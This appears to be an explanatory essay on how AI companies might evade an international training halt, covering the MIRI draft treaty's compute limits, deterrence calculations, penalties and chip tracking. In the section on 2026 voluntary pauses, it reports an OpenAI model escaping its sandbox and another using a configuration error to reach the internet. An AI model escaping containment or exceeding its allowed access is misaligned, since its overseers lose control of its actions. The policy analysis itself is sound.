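# How companies could evade an AI halt inside the countries that join it

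## What an AI halt would forbid, and which companies it would bind

An AI halt is a binding agreement among states to stop AI training above a set scale, and possibly some AI research, within their jurisdiction. Private companies do most of the training it would stop, so each participating state would have to make its own companies obey. A company that wanted to carry on might rent computers abroad, work through a foreign subsidiary or a shell company, pass training off as permitted work, or claim a research exemption. People disagree about whether such evasion would defeat a halt or whether governments could keep it small. No halt appears to be in force anywhere, so the evidence comes from draft agreements, US export controls on AI chips, and the record of other bans.

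### Training, inference and the size of a run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training creates or improves a model by repeatedly passing data through it and correcting the parameters until the results are good. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, as happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training uses enormous datasets to give the model its general abilities. Post-training then adapts the model, for example to hold a conversation or to reason through a problem at length.

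A halt is aimed at training, so AI companies could go on selling access to their existing models and would keep chips for that purpose. This makes the halt harder to enforce, because most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification points out. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that advocates a halt.) An inspector who finds a hall full of chips therefore learns little more than that training is possible there.

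Training runs are usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations they take. One operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is one FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can do per second. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, does about 990 trillion a second at 16-bit precision, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. An H100-equivalent is that much capacity, whatever chips supply it. US export controls use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,840 (990 times 16).

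### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The draft sets out a halt article by article, with commentary. They call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, but the draft is detailed enough to show which rules a company would break by evading the halt.

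The main limit is 10^24 FLOP, and training runs above it are illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission, and smaller runs do not. To get permission, the state must report the run beforehand to an international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, and provide all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The company may use only training methods on an approved list.

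The draft sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. This may well be the limit that matters most for an established AI company, which would already own strong models and be tempted to improve them. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

Some of those models are familiar. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. So the ceiling lies at a third to a fifth of the computing behind models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. The drafters chose a low figure on purpose. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing, and the drafters cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by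 a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years on would do the work of one 27 times larger today. (This is also why the draft restricts some research as well as training.)

FLOP limits are hard to police directly because nobody outside a building can see how much computation has been done inside it, so the draft also limits the machines. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster, and it may operate only in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can monitor. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, share fast network links, or work on a job together. The definition also includes a limit on their memory. Three ordinary servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would qualify. States would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately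 owned, but it would be monitored. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, because they wanted it to be high enough to leave hobbyists alone and low enough that an unregistered cluster could not do much harm. They also admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, so a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

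Sixteen H100s would take about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and about 18 days to complete one of 10^22 FLOP. Their combined peak speed is 16 × 989 trillion operations a second, or about 1.58 × 10^16. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, so 10^24 operations take 158 million seconds.

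The drafters calculate a shorter time, assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. They describe these assumptions as realistic but optimistic. Both sets of assumptions appear below, and the figures for 10^23 come from the same division.

| Limit in the draft | Total FLOP | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
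|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring begin | 10^22 | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 6 months | 73 days |
| Ban on any training run | 10^24 | 5 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues conclude that people with undeclared chips could reach the lowest limit but would find the prohibited scale "somewhat impractical". That seems right for the 10^24 FLOP limit on new models, because few companies would wait two to five years for a model that was unremarkable when they began. It is less convincing for the 10^23 FLOP limit on improving old models, because a cluster small enough to escape registration could reach it within six months. The company's gain might be limited, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is tight for training the largest models. Even so, the 16-chip rule protects the ban on new models much better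 than the ban on improving old ones.

Cost would hardly restrain a large company. Finishing a 10^24 FLOP training run in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 325 H100s, which cost around $10 million at the 2025 price. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1,300 H100s. The obstacle is the chance that someone notices the chips or asks what they are being used for.

### Treaty duties and national law

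The draft treaty would bind companies only through the states that join it. Under Article I, each state "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, and under Article IV it must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the limits. A company that did either would be breaking its own country's law only if that country had passed one. The drafters cite precedents for such laws. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department issued regulations for private firms. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

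Penalties therefore depend largely on what each legislature writes, and two companies in different participating states could face very different consequences for the same violation. The draft's express duty to impose penalties is in Article IX, on research, which requires them to be proportionate and strong enough to deter. For training, the draft lets each state choose its means of enforcement. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, acknowledges that the draft leaves enforcement largely open and thinks prison sentences are plausible for banned research.

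Article II counts unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which the text defines as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A company could not defend itself by saying it never intended to build such a system, even if that claim were reasonable. The article defines twenty terms but not "jurisdiction", so the text leaves unsettled how far a state's duty extends to a company's foreign subsidiaries or its contracts for chips in another country.

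The duties also extend beyond AI developers. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents of chips suited to AI would have to accept monitoring, including cloud providers, universities and firms that never train a model. Chip makers would be supervised from fabrication onwards, and sellers would need approval before moving AI chips. Companies in non-participating states would have no duties under the agreement, but participating states would normally refuse to sell them chips. The draft treats two states as indispensable: the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, and China, home to DeepSeek.

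### Companies that deceive and governments that look away

If a company keeps training during a halt, it may be deceiving its own government, or the government may be running a secret project, colluding with the company, or deliberately not looking. Strictly speaking, only the first case is company evasion, and it is the easier of the two to fight. A government that wants to enforce the halt can order every owner of a cluster to report it, demand sales records from chip distributors, question the technicians who build data centres, and send the police. Foreign inspectors have none of these powers in a country whose government is working against them.

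Much of the MIRI draft addresses the harder problem of verifying that rival states comply. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so they provide for challenge inspections (at short notice, on request) and for independent intelligence gathering by both countries. A state may not need all of these measures to police its own companies. MIRI says in a footnote that domestic companies "tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break laws", but gives no evidence. A halt would also give these companies an unusually strong reason to resist or break the law, since it would ban the activity on which they have built their business.

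The draft separates the two cases by requiring a state that discovers a run above the limits to report it to the Coalition Technical Body and stop it. If officials know about a run and keep quiet, the state itself is in breach, and the dispute becomes one between governments, with sanctions among the possible responses. In practice the two cases will be hard to tell apart, because an agency that is understaffed or reluctant to embarrass a national champion will discover few runs to report.

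Scher divides potential violators of a ban on AI research into three kinds, and the division also works for a ban on training. The first are covert state projects with expert security and perhaps secret data centres, which outsiders may not suspect exist. The second are established organisations that the authorities know about, that are very good at developing AI and that generally obey the law. Scher's examples are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains models on computers spread over many sites. The third are rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who may act from conviction and would probably progress slowly unless they found an entirely new method.

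Established AI companies therefore have the most skill and the least secrecy. Inspectors would know their names, their offices and most of their data centres. Scher would have these firms declare themselves and accept monitoring while they continued to serve existing models. But he assumes, without testing it, that they are "generally law-abiding". The evasion routes that worry regulators are largely ways for a known company to hide its involvement, by putting a contract in another firm's name or registering chips at an address in another country.

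### Voluntary pauses in 2026

Companies voluntarily stopped some training in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. That pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

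In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out a programme for slower development and disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

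In each case the company chose the date, length and scope, and outsiders had little means of checking. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, observes that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original schedule and the delay. It still concludes that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Ordinary company law thus made a claim about training somewhat more credible.

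Governments have so far asked companies for promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies (Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Recent US government documents use "super intelligence" to mean AI, without implying that it exceeds human abilities. The one-page accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) quoted the French group CeSIA's complaint that the call lacks teeth. On 3 December US officials and the accord's signatories agreed on dates for external auditors, internal controls and board reviews. The measures listed in CNA's *US administration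 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) include no limit on training.

The companies are not asking for a halt either. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants binding law that requires audits and limits how fast AI systems can improve their own successors, and he wrote that legislation was the only way to ensure widespread compliance.

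## The case that companies would keep training

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then at the AI research group EleutherAI, predicted that a pause would push some research underground. She expected illegal labs to form inside the countries that paused and to train on hardware in countries that had not. She also expected lawful labs to find loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building a model that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. She argued that enforcement would get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

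Her essay was part of an online debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* that the participants disagreed about whether a pause was possible. David Manheim, in *What's in a Pause?* (2023), wanted to ban some things immediately, but he saw no "reasonable way to monitor, much less enforce, any agreement". He also suspected that companies might use a voluntary pause as a smokescreen, carrying on as before and releasing their models slightly later.

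Belrose was assuming a pause that only some countries joined. She thought a global pause was unlikely, and dangerous if it happened, because the institutions enforcing it might become a permanent tyranny. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, had a similar worry in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). He did not see how restrictions could work unless governments and the major AI companies moved in the same direction. A halt that included the United States and China would commit the most important governments, but their companies might still have reasons to cheat.

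### What a secret lead is worth

A company that cheats on a halt gains more when its rivals comply, because its lead lasts longer. In an open race, a lead does not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If being ahead were worth $400 million a month, a six-month lead would be worth $2.4 billion. If a halt held rivals still for two years, the lead would be worth $9.6 billion, and Scher's group thinks a halt might have to last for decades.

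The same reasoning makes honest companies nervous. In 2023, an open letter asked AI labs to stop training for six months. City AM's *A six month pause on new artificial intelligence won’t stop the race* argued that companies that complied risked falling irreversibly behind competitors that ignored the letter or only claimed to support it.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more formal version, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In an outcome called Trust, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard goes as fast as it can. Subversion ends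 when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting its supply of chips does not end it. The newspaper applies the model to countries. If the result also holds for companies, a firm that thought the danger exaggerated would keep looking for a way to train even when chips were scarce.

A company would need only one method of evasion that worked. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. This was legal, so it proves little about cheating, but it shows how readily a determined developer changes its method. Chinese AI developers have likewise trained models in data centres abroad since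 US export controls limited their access to chips.

### The deterrence sum

In a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, breaking a rule is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a secret lead is worth $10 billion and the company puts the chance of detection at 30%, only a penalty above about $33 billion (10 divided by 0.3) will deter it from evading the halt.

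This assumes that the company keeps its lead after the authorities find out. If the authorities destroy the model, the company benefits only in the 70% of cases where nobody notices, and the necessary penalty falls to $23 billion (0.7 × 10 ÷ 0.3). The table gives both versions for a lead worth $10 billion.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the company keeps the model | Penalty needed if it loses the model |
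|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| 30% | $33 billion | $23 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 80% | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

A company with several routes open to it can choose one with a lower chance of detection. Inspectors might raise that chance to 80% in registered data centres, but if another route leaves it at 10%, the penalties needed to deter the company are those in the top row, less the value of the time and money it loses by taking that route. However, the company also has to keep its model hidden long enough to profit from it. If that takes three years and the chance of detection is 30% a year, the overall chance rises to 66%. A penalty of about $5 billion would then be enough, provided the authorities also took the model.

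### What companies have paid

Existing caps on fines are well below most of these figures. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. That fine alone would not deter the company from pursuing a $10 billion gain, even if detection were certain. A 3% fine would reach $33 billion only at a turnover of $1.1 trillion, which no company has.

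US export controls are a closer precedent, because they already govern the chips that a halt would have to track. The law caps civil penalties at a few hundred thousand dollars per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A company could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days with 325 H100s, which cost around $10 million. The civil penalty for selling those chips illegally in one transaction would be at most $20 million, however valuable the model trained on them.

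In April 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for supplying the Chinese company Huawei without licences. The Commerce Department called this its largest standalone administrative penalty and said it was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. By Becker's calculation, a penalty of twice the profit deters only companies that think they have at least a 50% chance of being caught. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty over sales to a Chinese military university and to pay about $140 million, roughly 3% of its 2024 revenue.

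A fine of more than $1 billion did not stop the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from deceiving the US government. In 2017 ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for shipping American equipment to Iran and North Korea. The next year the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and it barred American firms from supplying the company. ZTE halted its main operations within a month. The department lifted the ban that July, after President Trump had intervened and ZTE had agreed to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow and replace its board. The ban was more effective than the fine because it nearly put ZTE out of business, but the government was unwilling to keep it in place.

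Very large penalties do occur. The diesel-emissions scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, buybacks and settlements, about as much as the penalty required in the 30% row. Volkswagen still cheated for years, presumably because the people responsible thought discovery was unlikely or never imagined costs that high.

### Prison, dissolution and seized chips

Legislators can threaten more than fines. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal agency had written safety rules. His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or try to circumvent the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. That penalty is a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter, according to MeriTalk's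 *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Even a small chance of being dissolved could outweigh what a company gains by continuing to train. The New Indian Express puts the expected value of Anthropic's planned share listing at over $2 trillion. For a company worth that much, a 0.5% chance of dissolution would cancel out a gain of $10 billion. If the chance of detection were 30% and courts dissolved only one in twenty detected offenders, the expected loss would still be $30 billion.

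But a company of that size might also gain more, since a lead that raised its value by a tenth would be worth $200 billion. The halt would probably also lower the company's value, because investors are paying partly for future models that it could no longer build. If its value fell to $100 billion, the same odds of dissolution would mean an expected loss of only $1.5 billion. A company that expects the halt to ruin it has very little to lose, and raising the fine makes no difference once it exceeds everything the company owns.

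Losing a licence to run existing models would hurt a company that still had plenty of customers. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, a 30% chance of a one-year suspension means an expected loss of $15 billion in revenue, although the loss of profit would be smaller. Losing the offending chips would cost a large company almost nothing by comparison, since a cluster of 325 H100s costs $10 million. Seizure matters because it stops the training run. If inspectors also take the model, the right-hand column of the table applies.

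Prison works differently, because shareholders cannot serve the sentence for the executive who made the decision. An executive who is already rich might turn down another fortune if it carried even a small risk of ten years in prison. But that risk depends on prosecution and conviction as well as detection. If the chance of detection is 30% and one detected case in ten puts a senior person in prison, the executive's risk is 3%. US export law already allows 20 years in prison for wilful violations, yet the Commerce Department settled with Seagate as a civil matter. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on deterrence, which Scher cites, found that the certainty of detection deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Most of that research concerns individual offenders, but it suggests that doubling the inspections would achieve more than doubling the sentences. In Becker's calculation,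 the two have the same effect.

Companies could also fight the ban in court. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* points out that Congress's power to regulate commerce has limits, and that a moratorium might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects the receipt of information. No court has settled how far that protection extends to training. If a judge suspended the ban while the case went on, a company could train openly.

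### How better algorithms erode the limit

Even if the penalties deterred every illegal run, companies could still train more capable models each year under a fixed FLOP limit, because algorithms improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log r years. At a threefold rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years. At a sixfold rate, the same drop would take about 15 months.

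Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary a good deal. Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI found in 2020 that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months since 2012. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that for language models it halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

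| Improvement per year | Basis | Time for a tenfold fall | Equivalent today of a 10^24 FLOP run in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 4.4 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2.8 (range 1.8 to 5.3) | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.2 years (1.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 4 | Amodei's guess, January 2025 | 1.7 years | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 6 | Faster case | 1.3 years | 7.8 × 10^27 |

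The sixfold rate lies just outside the estimated range for language models, but all of these estimates predate 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. According to The New Indian Express, he attributes this to AI now building the next generation of AI. His claim doesn't measure algorithmic efficiency, since some of the speed may come from extra chips, but it makes sixfold a reasonable rate to plan for.

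Algorithmic progress helps illegal projects too, because they need fewer chips to reach the same capability. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same capability would take 325 H100s after about two years. In just under five years it would take 16, the largest cluster that the draft exempts from registration, though memory might still be a constraint on so small a cluster. With sixfold yearly progress, reaching that point would take three years. Chips also get cheaper. Belrose expected the computing that a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. Combined with threefold yearly progress in algorithms, that would cut the cost of a given capability roughly fourfold each year.

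These projections assume that research on algorithms continues, but the draft would largely prohibit it. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of today's pace, the tenfold fall would take 21 years instead of two. Progress might well slow by less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas, many of which need few chips to test, and because Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research by the time any agreement takes effect.

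Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Scher cites, found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. An average taken across much larger runs could therefore overstate how much a company gains if it stays under the limit.

Governments could lower the limit, and Scher and colleagues provide for changes after the agreement takes effect. But inspectors would then have to look for smaller clusters. A halt that controlled chips but not research would probably become much less effective within a few years.

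### Large companies with a model they cannot sell

This case is weakest on what a company would do with its secret model. It could not openly sell a forbidden product, and even a disguised release would be risky, because inspectors could test its products for unexplained gains in capability, which Scher lists as a verification method. The company could still use the model internally, to write software or guide research, or keep it until the halt ended, but that is worth less than open sales. If secrecy cut the value of the lead from $10 billion to $2 billion, the penalty needed to deter the company at a 30% chance of detection would be $6.7 billion. The EU's 3% ceiling would still be too low for a company with $50 billion in turnover, but suspending its licence could be enough.

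Large, prominent companies can still conceal what they do. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. American regulators had certified the aircraft, and the limitations came to light only after two crashes. Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring the exhaust of its cars on the road. They could not test a model that never leaves the company, and The New Indian Express argues that a data centre training a new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

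Boeing and Volkswagen are imperfect comparisons because both were concealing a defect in an otherwise lawful product. In a secret training run the whole project is illegal, so more of the staff would have to know they were breaking the law, and AI researchers do speak out. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) recounts that the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had been racing towards potentially record-breaking share offerings. Investors who want growth put pressure on a company to keep up, but it cannot raise money based on a model it has to hide.

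The chips for a run near the legal limit would cost around $10 million, which a large company could pay out of an ordinary budget, and a small team could carry out the run. But such a run would not produce much of a lead, because established companies already own models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take some 32,500 H100s, costing about $1 billion, and would be much harder to hide from a board, a power company or the staff. At first, the runs easiest to hide would therefore be the least worth the risk, though better algorithms would make small runs more worthwhile every year.

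Further training of an existing model is the main exception. Just 33 H100s could reach the draft's stricter limit on such training in 90 days, and customers would expect the company's products to get a little better anyway.

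## The case that evasion could be kept small

A cluster of 33 H100s fits in an ordinary room, but the sale of the chips left a record. People who think governments could enforce a halt rely on such records more than on finding the clusters. They include MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, and a group at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Most of their work is about how the United States and China could check on each other, but methods that work on a rival state should also work on a company.

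### Why the argument starts with chips

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but chips are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that large training runs need a lot of hardware, that governments can measure and withhold it, and that few companies control it. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate production of the fast memory these chips use, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

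Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would work today because nobody could build a secret factory able to make such chips. They also think inspectors could supervise known chips, cutting their power if necessary. They expect a halt to fail first at finding chips that are already hidden, which gets much harder as clusters shrink.

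If governments controlled new production, the stock of hidden chips could not grow. It would probably shrink, since AI chips usually last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. But millions of chips would already be in use when a halt began, and governments would have to find them.

### How governments would locate existing chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Data centres may be hard to detect, and better distributed training could let many small sites train a model together. An appendix to the MIRI draft describes how the tracking would work.

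Before the halt took effect, governments would start mapping clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. On the first day, everyone with a covered cluster would have to report it. Officials would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone removing chips. Owners who wanted security updates for their chips would have to accept location tracking.

Investigators would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a distributor sold a firm 2,000 chips and the firm declared 1,200, investigators would know to ask the firm about the other 800.

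Comparisons like this already turn up discrepancies. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. The gap does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar mismatch in customs data, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

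Electricity use provides another lead, since a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady loads, so inspectors would have to visit, but racks of servers are unmistakable from inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* suggests inspecting data centres for hidden rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear sites. It concedes that well-guarded sites, such as those under water, would be hard to find.

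For small clusters, the drafters rely more on money and police work. Governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips to a monitored site. Police could pose as dealers in unregistered chips.

The table shows the drafters' timetable, with running times based on their assumptions of 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. The outward signs come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

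| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering all larger clusters | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |

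The main text of the draft allows 120 days for all covered clusters, so the two-year deadline for the smallest reflects an expectation that they would take longer to find. A company with 900 chips could also finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, while its government would have until day 100 to register the cluster. This would do limited harm, since the company could have made the same run legally just before the halt.

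Satellites would help only with the larger sites. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Public records are more useful. Epoch AI has used them to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, although its catalogue of specific sites covers only 15% of the total. A government with the power to demand documents, which Epoch AI lacks, could presumably trace many of the rest.

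### Ready now or in five years

Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: that companies can spread training over distant sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules also cover secret uses by armies and intelligence agencies.

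Choussat and Khoja (2026), both at the Center for AI Safety, think a slowdown need not wait for new technology. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they propose placing inspectors inside AI companies and checking the chips those companies declare against suppliers' records. Scher and Thiergart also think physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, although they say most of the methods they survey need years of development.

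The disagreement is largely about secrecy. The Oxford group wants checks that a rival state could run without learning military or commercial secrets. A government checking its own companies can order them to open their records, so the five-year estimate is probably too pessimistic for company evasion. However, the MIRI draft also requires Chinese and American inspectors to approve medium-sized runs, and a company could obstruct those inspectors by citing the need to protect trade secrets.

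### Few researchers and a criminal ban

Chip controls cannot stop all research. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. A halt could hold back this kind of work only by deterring the people who do it.

Scher thinks the people who could contribute to frontier AI are few enough to watch. Estimates of their number run from thousands, if only technical staff at the leading companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer does. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. If the research became a crime, he expects most of them to stop, partly from fear of punishment and partly because of the stigma, and investors to withdraw as well. He therefore estimates that only 1% to 10% of the effort would remain, a figure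 he calls "speculative and sensitive to the credibility of enforcement".

Because of that last condition, the estimate is not independent evidence that enforcement would work. It also covers the whole field, and one large company could account for much of the evasion. If ten companies of equal size did all the frontier research, one that continued at full strength would account for the entire 10%. Scher's range therefore holds only if nearly all the leading companies obey.

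Most companies would probably comply with a halt. Companies that openly break the law lose customers, lenders and staff, and large firms have a lot to lose. But experience with export controls shows that employees of a well-known company may take the risk. US prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI puts the total at about 141,000 H100-equivalents but does not assume that all of them reached China.

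Automation would weaken the argument that evasion could be kept small because it depends on people's cooperation. Scher points out that once AI systems can do research themselves, a secret project needs only chips. Prison might still deter the executives who set it up, but the project could manage with far fewer scientists, and each person who refused to take part would slow it down less.

### How much cheating a halt could survive

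MIRI's drafters insist that nobody may build superintelligence even once, but their argument does not require preventing every illegal run. It requires only that cheating remain small and slow, and they accept the small risk from clusters below their threshold. Scher and Thiergart apply a similar standard to declared data centres, whose owners would have to show that the chip-hours left unverified were too few for a violation.

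Very few chips are enough to break the limit. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year, so 80 of them could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP within a year. That is about four chips in every million, if the world's 20.2 million chips are counted as H100-equivalents. Other proposals set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27.

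The number of missing chips is much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's computing stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two calculations, one based on indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legal supply chains, the other on the number of dealers in China and their sales. The result depends heavily on the share of diverted chips that has been detected. Epoch AI assumes this is about a quarter but allows for anything from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

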